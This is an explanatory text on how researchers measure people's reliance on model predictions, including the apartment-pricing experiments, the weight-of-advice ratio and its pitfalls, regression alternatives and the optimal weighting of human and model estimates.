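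Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. They then priced twelve new ones without feedback. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Ten were ordinary, and the other two had unusual layouts that led the model to predict far too high a price. The researchers always showed these two last because people may trust a model less after they see it make a mistake.

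The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case people had struggled with New York prices. In the third, 1,000 participants gave an estimate both before and after seeing the prediction, so that the researchers could calculate the weight of advice. They used its absolute form and left out cases in which the initial estimate already matched the prediction. The next table gives the averages for the ordinary apartments in the first and third experiments.

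| Measure | Two features, coefficients visible | Eight features, coefficients visible | Two features, coefficients hidden | Eight features, coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction (experiment 1) | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Deviation (experiment 1) | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error in estimating the selling price (experiment 1) | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
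| Deviation (experiment 3) | $123,000 | $125,000 | $142,000 | $131,000 |
| Weight of advice (experiment 3) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

### Understanding a model without following it more

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulation error, the size of the difference between a participant's guess of what the model would predict and its actual prediction. It averaged $132,000 among participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model and over $200,000 in the other three groups. Participants who saw all eight coefficients had the largest error, so seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

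The researchers found no sign that people followed the simple, visible model more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although they had expected this. The average deviations were $155,000 and $151,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment gave the same result at its lower prices, with a deviation of about $14,000 for both models. In the third experiment, the weights of advice were 0.64 and 0.60, a difference that again was not statistically significant.

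A large benefit from simplicity and visible coefficients is unlikely, at least for this task, because two different measures and three samples point the same way. In the first experiment, the observed difference in deviation was only $4,000, in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. This doesn't prove that presentation has no effect on reliance. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

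In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients deviated from the model more than the other groups did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. They suspect the display contained too much information. In the third experiment, participants gave about the same weight to predictions that the researchers attributed to a "human expert", with an average of 0.61.

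People would also have done better to follow the model more closely on the ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, participants without a model missed the actual price by $331,000 on average. Having a model reduced that error to between $232,000 and $248,000, depending on the version they saw. Copying the model's predictions would have reduced it to about $180,000, the model's own average error.

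### Apartments that the model overpriced

Copying the model's predictions was a bad strategy for the last two apartments. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted about $1.5 million, more than $1 million of which came from the bathrooms. This apartment had no selling price, but the researchers were confident that the prediction was far too high.

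For these apartments, a large deviation was a good sign because it suggested that the participant had noticed the problem and corrected for it. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, since anyone who can see that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can work out why it overvalues a small apartment with three bathrooms. Instead, seeing the coefficients made participants worse at correcting the error.

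| Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model | $1.48 million | $1.36 million |
| Eight-feature model | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |

Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction. In the second experiment, the prediction was about $150,000, and average estimates were again closer to it for the models with visible coefficients ($146,000 and $136,000) than for those with hidden ones ($132,000 and $122,000).

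The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. The groups did not differ detectably in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but participants who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the actual selling price in both experiments. Participants without a model made smaller errors than those with one, probably because the model's high prediction pulled estimates upward.

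In the third experiment, however, participants who saw the coefficients corrected both predictions about as well as those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations, one of which is that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. This distraction would matter less in the third experiment because participants had already priced every apartment.

The second explanation is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen or produced. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess about the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its high predictions quite accurately, so they had a high number on the screen. Those who could not see the coefficients tended to assume that the model would allow for the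 strange layout, and guessed too low. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own initial price instead.

The fourth experiment tested these explanations with 800 new participants. It removed the step where people guessed the model's prediction, so that this guess could no longer act as an anchor. All participants used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. They saw two invented apartments with three bathrooms each, one of 726 square feet and the other of 350. For these apartments, half of the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

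This time the researchers measured deviation as the signed difference, u2 − m. An absolute deviation of $200,000 could come from someone who corrected the model's inflated price by lowering it or from someone who raised it further.

As before, participants who saw the coefficients but no warning corrected the model less on both apartments than those who saw neither. These participants had not guessed the model's prediction, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, participants corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a detectable difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the layout, though the researchers did not measure attention directly.

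The warning appeared only on apartments that the model had overpriced, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps people distinguish good predictions from bad ones or simply makes them deviate more. Testing this would also require unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly. If people deviated just as much from those predictions, the warning would have reduced reliance without making it more appropriate.

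The experiments also covered only members of the public, one kind of model and one subject area, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge. An estate agent who already knows what an extra bathroom is worth might make better use of a visible coefficient.

### First estimates that drift toward the model

The third experiment originally had a different procedure. In a pilot study, participants estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. The researchers expected initial estimates to be similar in all groups because participants made them before seeing the prediction for that apartment.

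Participants who could see the two-feature model's coefficients gave initial estimates closer to its predictions than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the model's rule ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) from earlier apartments and were applying it to new ones before they saw the model's prediction.

Learning of this kind may be good for the user, but it distorts the weight of advice. Suppose the user in the rental example has learned from a simple model's predictions for several other apartments, so their initial estimate is $2,600 instead of $2,400. They then see the prediction of $2,800 and settle on $2,650.

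| | Without earlier learning | With earlier learning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | $2,400 | $2,600 |
| Final estimate | $2,500 | $2,650 |
| Deviation | $300 | $150 |
| Update | $100 | $50 |
| Weight of advice | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weight of advice is the same in both cases, although the model influenced the second user much more. Without the model, that user would have said $2,400, so the model moved them $250 out of a possible $400, or 63 percent of the way. The formula leaves out the first $200 because that movement happened before the measurement began. Deviation falls, but a researcher can't tell from deviation alone whether the user learned from the model beforehand or gave more weight to this particular prediction.

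The researchers solved the problem by collecting all twelve initial estimates before they introduced the model. Participants did not yet know they would see a model or could revise their answers. In the second half of the experiment, they returned to each apartment, saw a reminder of their initial estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. The version of the model could no longer affect the initial estimates, so the researchers could compare weights between groups.

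This procedure is less realistic, because people who use a model at work usually see one case after another and learn as they go. Collecting every initial estimate in advance deliberately keeps that learning out of the starting point. This suits an experiment comparing two ways of presenting a model, but not one meant to measure how much a model changes people's judgement over a month of use. For that, a group that never sees the model is a better comparison.

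The same drift can also occur in experiments that ask for an initial estimate immediately before each prediction. McGrath and colleagues, for example, had participants guess the rent of one apartment and revise that guess before moving on to the next. A researcher who uses this design can at least check whether the groups' initial estimates differ and whether those estimates move closer to the model's predictions during the experiment.

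### Whether a first estimate changes reliance

Collecting initial estimates in advance keeps them comparable but does not remove the effect of asking for them. The first and third apartment experiments suggest that this effect could be large. Both used the same ten ordinary apartments at the same prices. Across the four versions of the model, participants' final prices deviated from the model's prediction by an average of about $154,000 in the first experiment, where they gave no price of their own before seeing the prediction, and about $130,000 in the third, where they did.

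This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways. In the first, participants practised with the model on ten apartments and saw it make mistakes, including one of nearly $500,000. In the third, participants practised on three apartments without the model, so they had less reason to doubt it.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies designed to test whether the order of estimates and advice matters. Some people made an estimate, saw advice and then revised, while others saw the advice before they had formed an opinion. Fewer of the second group's estimates ended up near the advice, although anchoring might have been expected to keep them close to it. The advice was the median of other people's estimates, so there was no obvious reason to avoid it.

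Rader and colleagues call this the "push-away" effect and link it to lower confidence in the advice. People who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further clues. One possible reason is that people who start from someone else's number have to adjust it to feel they have made their own estimate, while people who already have a number can move toward the advice and still feel they contributed.

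According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, people who made their own estimate before seeing advice were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice than people who saw the advice first. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

If people treat model predictions the same way, a two-stage experiment will make users who see the prediction immediately seem more willing to accept good predictions and more resistant to bad ones than they are. No simple correction can fix this, because the bias would depend on how good the prediction is.

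Some users' initial estimates may not reflect any opinion they actually held. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) distinguish between people who form a preliminary view before hearing from others and people who know too little to form one, whose only task is to combine the advice they receive. For example, someone who has just moved to a new country may have no idea what an apartment there costs. If an experimenter insists on a number, they might say $1,000, then switch to $2,800 when they see that the prediction is $2,800. The formula gives the prediction a weight of 1, but this person had no opinion of their own to weigh against it.

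An experimenter can measure the effect of asking for an initial estimate by randomly assigning some participants to skip it. The experimenter can't calculate weight of advice for these participants, but can still compare their deviation from the prediction with that of participants who estimated first.

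## Problems with the weight-of-advice ratio and the models that replace it

Even when a user's initial estimate reflects a real opinion, the weight of advice can mislead. It divides the change in the user's estimate by the gap between the initial estimate and the prediction, and that gap can be zero or close to it.

### When the first estimate is close to the prediction

If a user guesses $2,800 and the model also predicts $2,800, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers usually drop these cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. The dropped cases all come from users who already agreed with the model, so they are not a random sample. If users learn to anticipate the predictions of one version of a model better than those of the others, more of that version's cases will be dropped.

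Near matches do more damage because they stay in the data. Suppose one user estimates the rents of three apartments.

| Initial estimate | Prediction | Final estimate | Gap | Move | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $2,800 | $2,500 | $400 | $100 | 0.25 |
| $2,000 | $2,400 | $2,100 | $400 | $100 | 0.25 |
| $2,790 | $2,800 | $2,820 | $10 | $30 | 3.0 |

The user moved a quarter of the way to the model's prediction twice and barely changed their estimate for the last apartment. Yet their mean weight is 1.17, as if they typically went beyond the prediction.

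To see why this happens, suppose the user moves a share w of the gap but also makes a small change e that has nothing to do with the prediction, perhaps because they rounded their answer or remembered the parking space. Then

u2 − u1 = w × (m − u1) + e,

and dividing by the gap gives

weight of advice = w + e / (m − u1).

If w is 0.25, the user should have raised their last estimate by $2.50, so the other $27.50 is unrelated to the prediction. That $27.50 adds 2.75 to the weight when divided by the $10 gap, but would have added only 0.07 if the gap had been $400.

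Fitting a line avoids this division. A least-squares slope through the origin is the single weight that best predicts all three moves from their gaps, in the sense that it minimises the sum of squared errors:

w = Σ(gap × move) / Σ(gap²) = 80,300 / 320,100 = 0.25.

This slope is also an average of the three ratios, but it weights each ratio by its squared gap. The apartment with the $10 gap therefore counts for 0.03 percent of the result instead of a third.

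Ratios cause statistical problems in other fields too. *Ratios* (2007), a statistical guide for researchers, uses simulations to show that the most common ways of calculating confidence limits for a ratio can be far less reliable than their stated confidence level implies. It also repeats an old warning that ratios can produce spurious correlations. Plotting the weight of advice against the gap carries this risk because the gap is the weight's denominator.

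### Cutting and dropping extreme values

Most researchers either cut extreme weights back to a limit or drop them. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which asked people to work out a monthly savings payment before and after they saw GPT's answer, limited weights to between 0 and 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes a different convention, which limits weights to between −1 and 1.

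The next table applies several rules to the three apartments. The last column shows the results if the user had lowered their final estimate for the last apartment by $30 instead of raising it.

| Rule | Mean weight, last estimate raised by $30 | Mean weight, last estimate lowered by $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every value | 1.17 | −0.83 |
| Cut to between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Cut to between −1 and 1 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
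| Drop values outside 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drop gaps under $20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least-squares slope instead of a mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Replacing weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1 can turn random noise into bias. When people's initial estimates are very close to the prediction, changes unrelated to the prediction push about half of the weights above 1 and half below 0. After replacement, these weights average about 0.5 however much attention people paid to the prediction.

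Dropping values outside the range gives the right answer here but would be a poor choice in a study of whether people react against a model, because it removes everyone who moved away from the prediction. Dropping responses with small gaps is safer, though the researcher has to choose a threshold, preferably before seeing the data.

These rules do not always change the average weight much. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* recalculated its averages with four different minimum gaps, with and without cutting. The average was 0.41 every time for personal AI and between 0.42 and 0.45 for a human expert. Small gaps were rare in that experiment, where forecasts could range from 0 to 1,000 and only 3 of the 414 rounds with a single source of advice had a gap of less than 5. The three apartments show what can go wrong when small gaps are common, as they will be if users are knowledgeable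 and the model is good.

### Declining, adopting and compromising

A mean can also mislead when every ratio is well behaved, because individual responses may not resemble the average. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* partly addresses this by reporting the share of participants who changed their answer at all, and then the weights of those who did. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, go further and distinguish between declining the advice (a weight of 0), adopting it (1), and compromising (anything in between).

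Their model has two stages. In the first, the person declines with probability d, adopts with probability a, or compromises with the remaining probability, 1 − d − a. If they compromise, the second stage determines how far they move. The model draws this weight from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, with mean μ. The average weight of advice is therefore

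a + (1 − d − a) × μ.

Suppose a rental website tests two ways of displaying its predictions.

| | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Average weight when compromising | Overall average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Display B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The overall averages are identical, but most users of display A ignore the prediction and most users of display B give it some weight. To improve display A, a designer would need to find out why so many people reject the prediction outright, which the figure of 0.30 does not show.

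A researcher can let each part of the model depend on features of the situation, such as who gave the advice or how far it was from the initial estimate. Logistic regression relates these features to the probabilities of declining and adopting, and beta regression relates them to the size and spread of the compromises. So the same feature can have one effect on whether people compromise and another on how far they move when they do.

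Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the ratios in each clustered at 0, at 1 and in between. One was a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues on "algorithm appreciation", the tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu traced this tendency to the first stage. When the advice came from an algorithm, both experts and members of the public were more likely to adopt it outright, but those who compromised did not move further toward it.

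Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgement. That is an interpretation, since a weight of 0 could come from someone who dismissed the prediction at a glance or someone who thought about it for five minutes. Response times would help distinguish these cases.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the frequency of each response varied widely between studies and between individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Adoption was more common on Bo and colleagues' jar task, where participants moved more than 99 percent of the way to GPT-4o's number in about a third of trials.

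### How distance changes the weight

People may also respond differently to a prediction depending on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv (2004) found that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their initial estimate, but sorted distances into only three categories and so could not have detected a change in the pattern within a category.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, studied distance in finer detail in six experiments. In the first, 27 students each estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. The researchers told the students that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the same task, but a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's initial estimate by 5 to 75 percent, in steps of 5 percent. For someone who guessed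 a rent of $2,400, the nearest advice would have been $2,280 or $2,520, and the furthest $600 or $4,200.

The weight of advice was low when the advice was closest to the initial estimate, rose steeply as the distance grew, and then slowly declined. The low weights for close advice came mainly from students who did not change their estimate at all, which happened in about 80 percent of cases when the advice was only 5 percent away. That share fell quickly as the distance grew and changed little once the advice was 20 percent or more away. The overall pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods.

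Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small range around their own estimate as practically equivalent to it. A user who has guessed $2,400 may regard a prediction of $2,520 as agreement and see no reason to revise the guess. Rounding could have a similar effect, because someone who thinks in steps of $100 cannot move a quarter of the way to $2,520.

Unlike the weight, the size of the move kept growing roughly linearly with distance. This is evidence against an older theory of attitude change, in which moderately different messages shift opinions the most and very different ones shift them less. The researchers note that more extreme advice might still have produced smaller moves.

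The distance between users' initial estimates and a model's predictions can distort comparisons between models. Suppose initial estimates are usually within 5 percent of one model's predictions and about 25 percent away from another's. Users might give the first model a lower average weight simply because they already agree with it. A fair comparison would use cases with similar distances or include distance in the analysis.

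### Influence at zero weight

Students in the first distance experiment also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was close to their initial estimate, which is also when they were most likely to leave that estimate unchanged. Once the advice was more than about 35 to 40 percent away, the gain in confidence was no longer distinguishable from zero.

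A user who keeps their estimate of $2,400 after seeing a prediction of $2,420 has a weight of advice of 0, but may now be sure enough to sign a lease without checking other listings. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure that would capture this gain in confidence. People report how likely they think each possible answer is, before and after the advice, and the measure uses the change in the whole distribution instead of in a single best guess. Greater confidence is not always an improvement, and the paper is about how advice can make people more overconfident.

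Advice can also influence later estimates. In three experiments with control groups, Schultze and colleagues (2025) found that people's initial estimates became more accurate after they had received advice on earlier questions of the same type, particularly when the advice was good. A user with a weight of 0 therefore did not change this estimate, but may still have learned something from the prediction that affects later ones.

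### Regression weights

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weight from many judgements at once. For user i and apartment j, the basic equation is

u2ij = wij × mij + (1 − wij) × u1ij + eij.

This is the same weighted average as before, with an error term added. The weight has an equation of its own:

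wij = b0 + pi + aj + b1 × xij.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | the weight on the prediction for an average user and an average apartment, when x is 0 |
| pi | how much more or less weight user i gives to predictions in general |
| aj | how much more or less weight users give to the prediction for apartment j |
| b1 | how much the weight changes when x rises by 1; x could be 1 if the user can see the model's coefficients and 0 if not |
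| eij | the part of the final estimate that the weighted average does not explain |

Suppose b0 is 0.40, the user in the rental example tends to give predictions 0.10 less weight than other people do, and this apartment's prediction receives 0.05 less weight than most. If x is 0, the weight is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the equation predicts a final estimate of 0.25 × $2,800 + 0.75 × $2,400 = $2,500.

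Because the regression doesn't divide by the gap between the initial estimate and the prediction, a researcher can include cases where the two are equal, as well as cases where users overshot the prediction or moved away from it. When the two are equal, the equation predicts that the user will not change the estimate, and any change becomes part of the error. The terms for users and apartments also keep a few stubborn people or unusual listings from being mistaken for an effect of the display.

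Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) used such a model in *Time for an Update*. They asked 297 people how likely each of 20 psychological hypotheses was to be true, showed them the results of 4 to 12 invented studies of each, and asked again. The share of studies that supported the hypothesis served as the advice.

The estimated b0 was 0.63, and it varied far more between people (standard deviation 0.24) than between hypotheses (0.05). Each additional study raised the weight by about 0.0125, so 12 studies received about 0.10 more weight than 4. People who considered themselves experts on a topic gave the evidence much less weight, although the researchers had chosen hypotheses that no one seemed to have studied.

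Regression can also separate the influence of several sources of advice, which a single ratio cannot do. In some rounds of the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants saw recommendations from both an employer's AI system and a personal one. The fitted weights were 0.37 for the employer's system, 0.28 for the personal one and 0.35 for the participant's own initial forecast.

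### Letting the weights vary freely

The equation above requires the weights on the initial estimate and the prediction to add up to 1. Some researchers prefer to drop this assumption and use polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of the two numbers:

u2 = c0 + c1 × u1 + c2 × m + c3 × u1² + c4 × u1 × m + c5 × m² + e.

The ordinary weighted average is the special case in which c1 and c2 add up to 1 and the other coefficients are 0, so a researcher can test the weighted average instead of assuming it. For example, if users add $50 to every estimate on a second look, c0 will be 50. In the ratio, the extra $50 would count as movement toward the prediction or away from it.

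The squared and product terms allow the effect of the prediction to depend on its size and on the initial estimate. Users might, for example, follow predictions above their own estimate more readily than predictions below it. Raising the prediction by a dollar changes the final estimate by approximately c2 + c4 × u1 + 2 × c5 × m dollars. The disadvantage is that the weight is no longer a single number, so the researcher has to plot the fitted surface or report the effect at several chosen values.

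### What the models cost

These models need more data than a ratio, which requires only one judgement. Participants in *GPT has become financially literate* answered a single question, so no analysis could separate each person's general willingness to take advice from their reaction to that question. Schreiner and colleagues had 20 judgements from each person, almost 6,000 in total.

Regression avoids the ratio's sensitivity to small gaps but is sensitive to large ones. Suppose a user types $24,000 instead of $2,400 by mistake, sees a prediction of $2,800 and settles on $2,500. Adding this case to the two ordinary apartments in the first table of this section would raise the least-squares slope from 0.25 to 1.01, because its squared gap is more than a thousand times larger than theirs combined. The mean of the three ratios would be 0.50, which is also wrong but less so. Researchers who use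 regression therefore need rules for excluding implausible estimates, and may want to express estimates as percentages or logarithms so that expensive apartments don't dominate.

Results can depend on which terms the researcher includes in the model. When Schreiner and colleagues included the distance between the evidence and people's initial beliefs only as a linear term, it had no detectable effect on the weight. When they added a logarithmic term, both terms were significant. They had to add 1 to every distance before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Together, the two coefficients imply that the weight peaked when the evidence was about 47 percentage points from the initial belief, where it was about 0.12 higher than when the two matched. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it needs confirmation.

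Neither the regression nor the three-response model fixes every problem with the ratio. A user who ignores half of the predictions and copies the other half can have a regression weight of 0.5 without ever settling on a value between their own estimate and the prediction. The three-response model would reveal this pattern, but it starts from ratios, which are still undefined when the user's initial estimate equals the prediction. The researcher must also still truncate or drop ratios below 0 and above 1.

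Different models can also give different impressions of the same study. Rebholz (2023), a conference poster, reports a regression analysis of one of Logg and colleagues' experiments in which members of the public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, but experts made no distinction between the two. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed Logg and colleagues' data and found that experts, too, adopted algorithmic advice more often than human advice. Both findings can be true if experts adopted algorithmic advice more often but also declined it more often, or moved less toward it when they compromised.

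### One experiment, two sets of weights

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports both an averaged ratio and a regression weight for the same judgements. Its 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The researchers chose all the advice numbers in advance and labelled them as coming from an employer's AI system, a personal AI system or a human expert. Each participant saw each source on its own in two rounds.

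| Source of advice | Average ratio | Pooled least-squares weight | 95% interval for pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| Personal AI system | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 |

The researchers calculated the average ratio after dropping gaps of less than 5 and limiting values to between 0 and 1. They calculated the pooled weight by fitting one slope to all participants' judgements for each source. People gave personal AI less weight than their own forecast according to the average ratio, but slightly more according to the pooled weight.

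The two measures also rank the sources differently. The employer's system has the lowest average ratio but the highest pooled weight. Neither ranking is reliable, because the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and none of the differences between the average ratios was statistically significant. The sources also appeared with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain any difference.

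The two measures differ because least squares gives more influence to rounds where the prediction is far from the user's estimate. Suppose a user ignores a prediction $100 away from their estimate and moves $240 toward one $400 away. The ratios are 0 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.30, but the least-squares slope is 0.56. Since the pooled weights were much higher than the average ratios, participants must have tended to move a larger share of the way toward predictions that were further from their estimates. The rules for dropping and cutting values can't explain the difference, since changing them barely affected the average ratios.

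The average ratio describes how much of the distance from their initial forecast to the advice people covered in a typical round. The pooled weight is better for predicting final forecasts when the goal is to minimize squared error, which depends most on rounds with large disagreements. Estimating how a particular user responds would take more than two rounds per source.

### What a study should report

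Researchers who report a weight of advice should give its formula, including whether it is signed or absolute, and state how many cases had a zero gap, a small gap, or a weight below 0 or above 1. They should also say how they handled these cases and whether they decided this in advance. Repeating the analysis under another reasonable rule takes little effort and shows whether the choice of rule affected the results.

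Researchers should report the mean weight of advice alongside the shares of people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised, and the average weight among those who compromised. They should also report the typical gap between initial estimates and the advice in each condition, since a difference in weights may only reflect a difference in gaps. If each participant made enough judgements, a regression weight is a useful check on the average ratio. If the two disagree, researchers should look at how the weight changes with the gap before choosing one as the main result.

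When users have to ask for a prediction, the study should also record whether they saw it. In another part of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI system's recommendation. When the code had ten characters and the time limit was eight seconds, they tried in 58 of 138 rounds but succeeded in only 27. The recommendation stayed hidden in the other 31, so it would be a mistake to count these participants as having seen and declined it.

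Finally, researchers should publish the initial estimate, prediction and final estimate for every case, so that anyone can recalculate the weights under a different rule or fit a different model.

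## How far a user should move

Whether a weight of advice of 0.25 means the user relied on the model too little depends on how accurate the user and the model usually are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. With this information, a researcher can calculate the optimal weight, which gives the smallest expected squared error.

### Deriving the optimal weight

Suppose the user's initial estimates and the model's predictions are both unbiased, meaning that each set of errors averages zero over many apartments. Let s_h be the standard deviation of the user's errors, s_a the standard deviation of the model's errors, and r the correlation between the user's errors and the model's. The correlation is positive if the user and the model tend to err in the same direction on the same apartments, and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

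The final estimate is a weighted average of two numbers, so its error is the same weighted average of their errors:

final error = (1 − w) × user's error + w × model's error.

Squaring this and averaging over many apartments gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)² × s_h² + w² × s_a² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × s_h × s_a.

As w rises from 0, this quantity traces a U-shaped curve. The slope is zero at the lowest point:

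−2 × (1 − w) × s_h² + 2 × w × s_a² + 2 × (1 − 2w) × r × s_h × s_a = 0.

Solving for w gives the optimal weight, w*:

w* = (s_h² − r × s_h × s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2 × r × s_h × s_a).

In the rental example, if s_h is $300 for the user, s_a is $200 for the model, and r is 0.3, the optimal weight is 72,000 / 94,000 = 0.77. The next table compares it with other weights. "Typical error" means the square root of the expected squared error.

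| Strategy | Weight on the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial estimate | 0 | $300 |
| Move as the user did | 0.25 | $245 |
| Average the two numbers | 0.50 | $204 |
| Use the optimal weight | 0.77 | $187 |
| Copy the model | 1 | $200 |

With the optimal weight, the user would have settled on about $2,706 instead of $2,500.

Small departures from the optimal weight, w*, add little error. A weight of w adds (w − w*)² × 94,000 to the expected squared error, where 94,000 is the expected squared gap between the initial estimate and the prediction. Any weight between 0.53 and 1 gives a typical error of $200 or less. A researcher should not treat the difference between weights of 0.7 and 0.8 as important, but a weight of 0.25 increases the error substantially.

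### When the user and the model make the same mistakes

The user's own estimate is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the model's. In the next table, s_h stays at $300 and s_a at $200, and only the correlation between the errors changes.

| r | Optimal weight | Typical error with optimal weight | Typical error with averaging | Typical error with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | $166 | $180 | $200 |
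| 0.3 | 0.77 | $187 | $204 | $200 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | $199 | $225 | $200 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | $195 | $238 | $200 |

The optimal weight exceeds 1 when r is greater than s_a / s_h, which is 0.67 here. With a correlation of 0.8, the user should move from $2,400 past the prediction of $2,800 to about $2,894. A correlation this high means that the user's errors tend to be larger versions of the model's, so if the user's estimate is below the model's, the model is probably too low as well. The benefit over copying the prediction is only $5, and a researcher would need a precise estimate of r to rely on that benefit.

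*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) traces correlated errors to shared information. In its model, the user and the AI each average a set of equally informative cues. If the user has 20 cues, the AI has 45, and they share 9, their errors have the same correlation (0.3) and ratio of spreads (3 to 2) as in the rental example. If the AI had all of the user's cues, the optimal weight on its prediction would be 1. The weight could never exceed 1, because both use their cues efficiently and so neither exaggerates the other's errors.

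Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice on squared error into the largest improvement possible, given what the person already knows, and the loss from using the advice imperfectly. In the rental example, ideal weighting would reduce the expected squared error from 90,000 to about 34,900, a gain of 55,100. With a weight of 0.25, the user gets about 30,100 of that gain and misses the other 25,000.

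The loss can exceed the gain if people treat the AI's information as independent of their own, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Suppose a weak model uses only five cues, all among the user's 20. Its errors have a standard deviation of $600, compared with $300 for the user's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. The optimal weight on the model's prediction is 0 because it adds nothing to what the user already knows. A user who knows both standard deviations but assumes the errors are uncorrelated would give the prediction a weight of 0.2, which would raise the standard deviation of their errors from $300 to $317.

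Amin and colleagues conclude that even people who neglect correlation benefit from AI advice when overlap is low. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes their judgments worse and a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, assisted people never do better than both the unaided person and the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for decision-makers who know only a range of possible error patterns. As the errors become more correlated, the AI must be more accurate and the human noisier to justify relying on the AI.

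### Bias and past cases

The formula changes if the user or the model is biased. If their average errors are b_h and b_a, respectively, then s_h² becomes s_h² + b_h², s_a² becomes s_a² + b_a², and r × s_h × s_a becomes r × s_h × s_a + b_h × b_a.

If the model in the example overestimates rents by $150 on average, the optimal weight falls from 0.77 to 0.62 and the typical error rises from $187 to $213. A user who knows about the bias can bring the typical error back to $187 by subtracting $150 from each prediction and then using the original weight of 0.77. When both sources are biased in the same direction, no weight between 0 and 1 can remove the bias, because a weighted average of two numbers that are too high is also too high.

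A researcher with records of past cases can estimate the optimal weight directly. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives a formula for the best weight on the human, limited to values between 0 and 1. Rewritten as a weight on the model, it is

w* = Σ(gap × needed move) / Σ(gap²),

where the gap is m − u1 and the needed move is y − u1. This is the least-squares slope that researchers use to measure reliance, with the true value in place of the final estimate. Suppose the gaps on three apartments were $400, $400 and −$200, and the user needed to move $300, $200 and −$150 to reach the true rents. The estimated optimal weight is 230,000 / 360,000 = 0.64.

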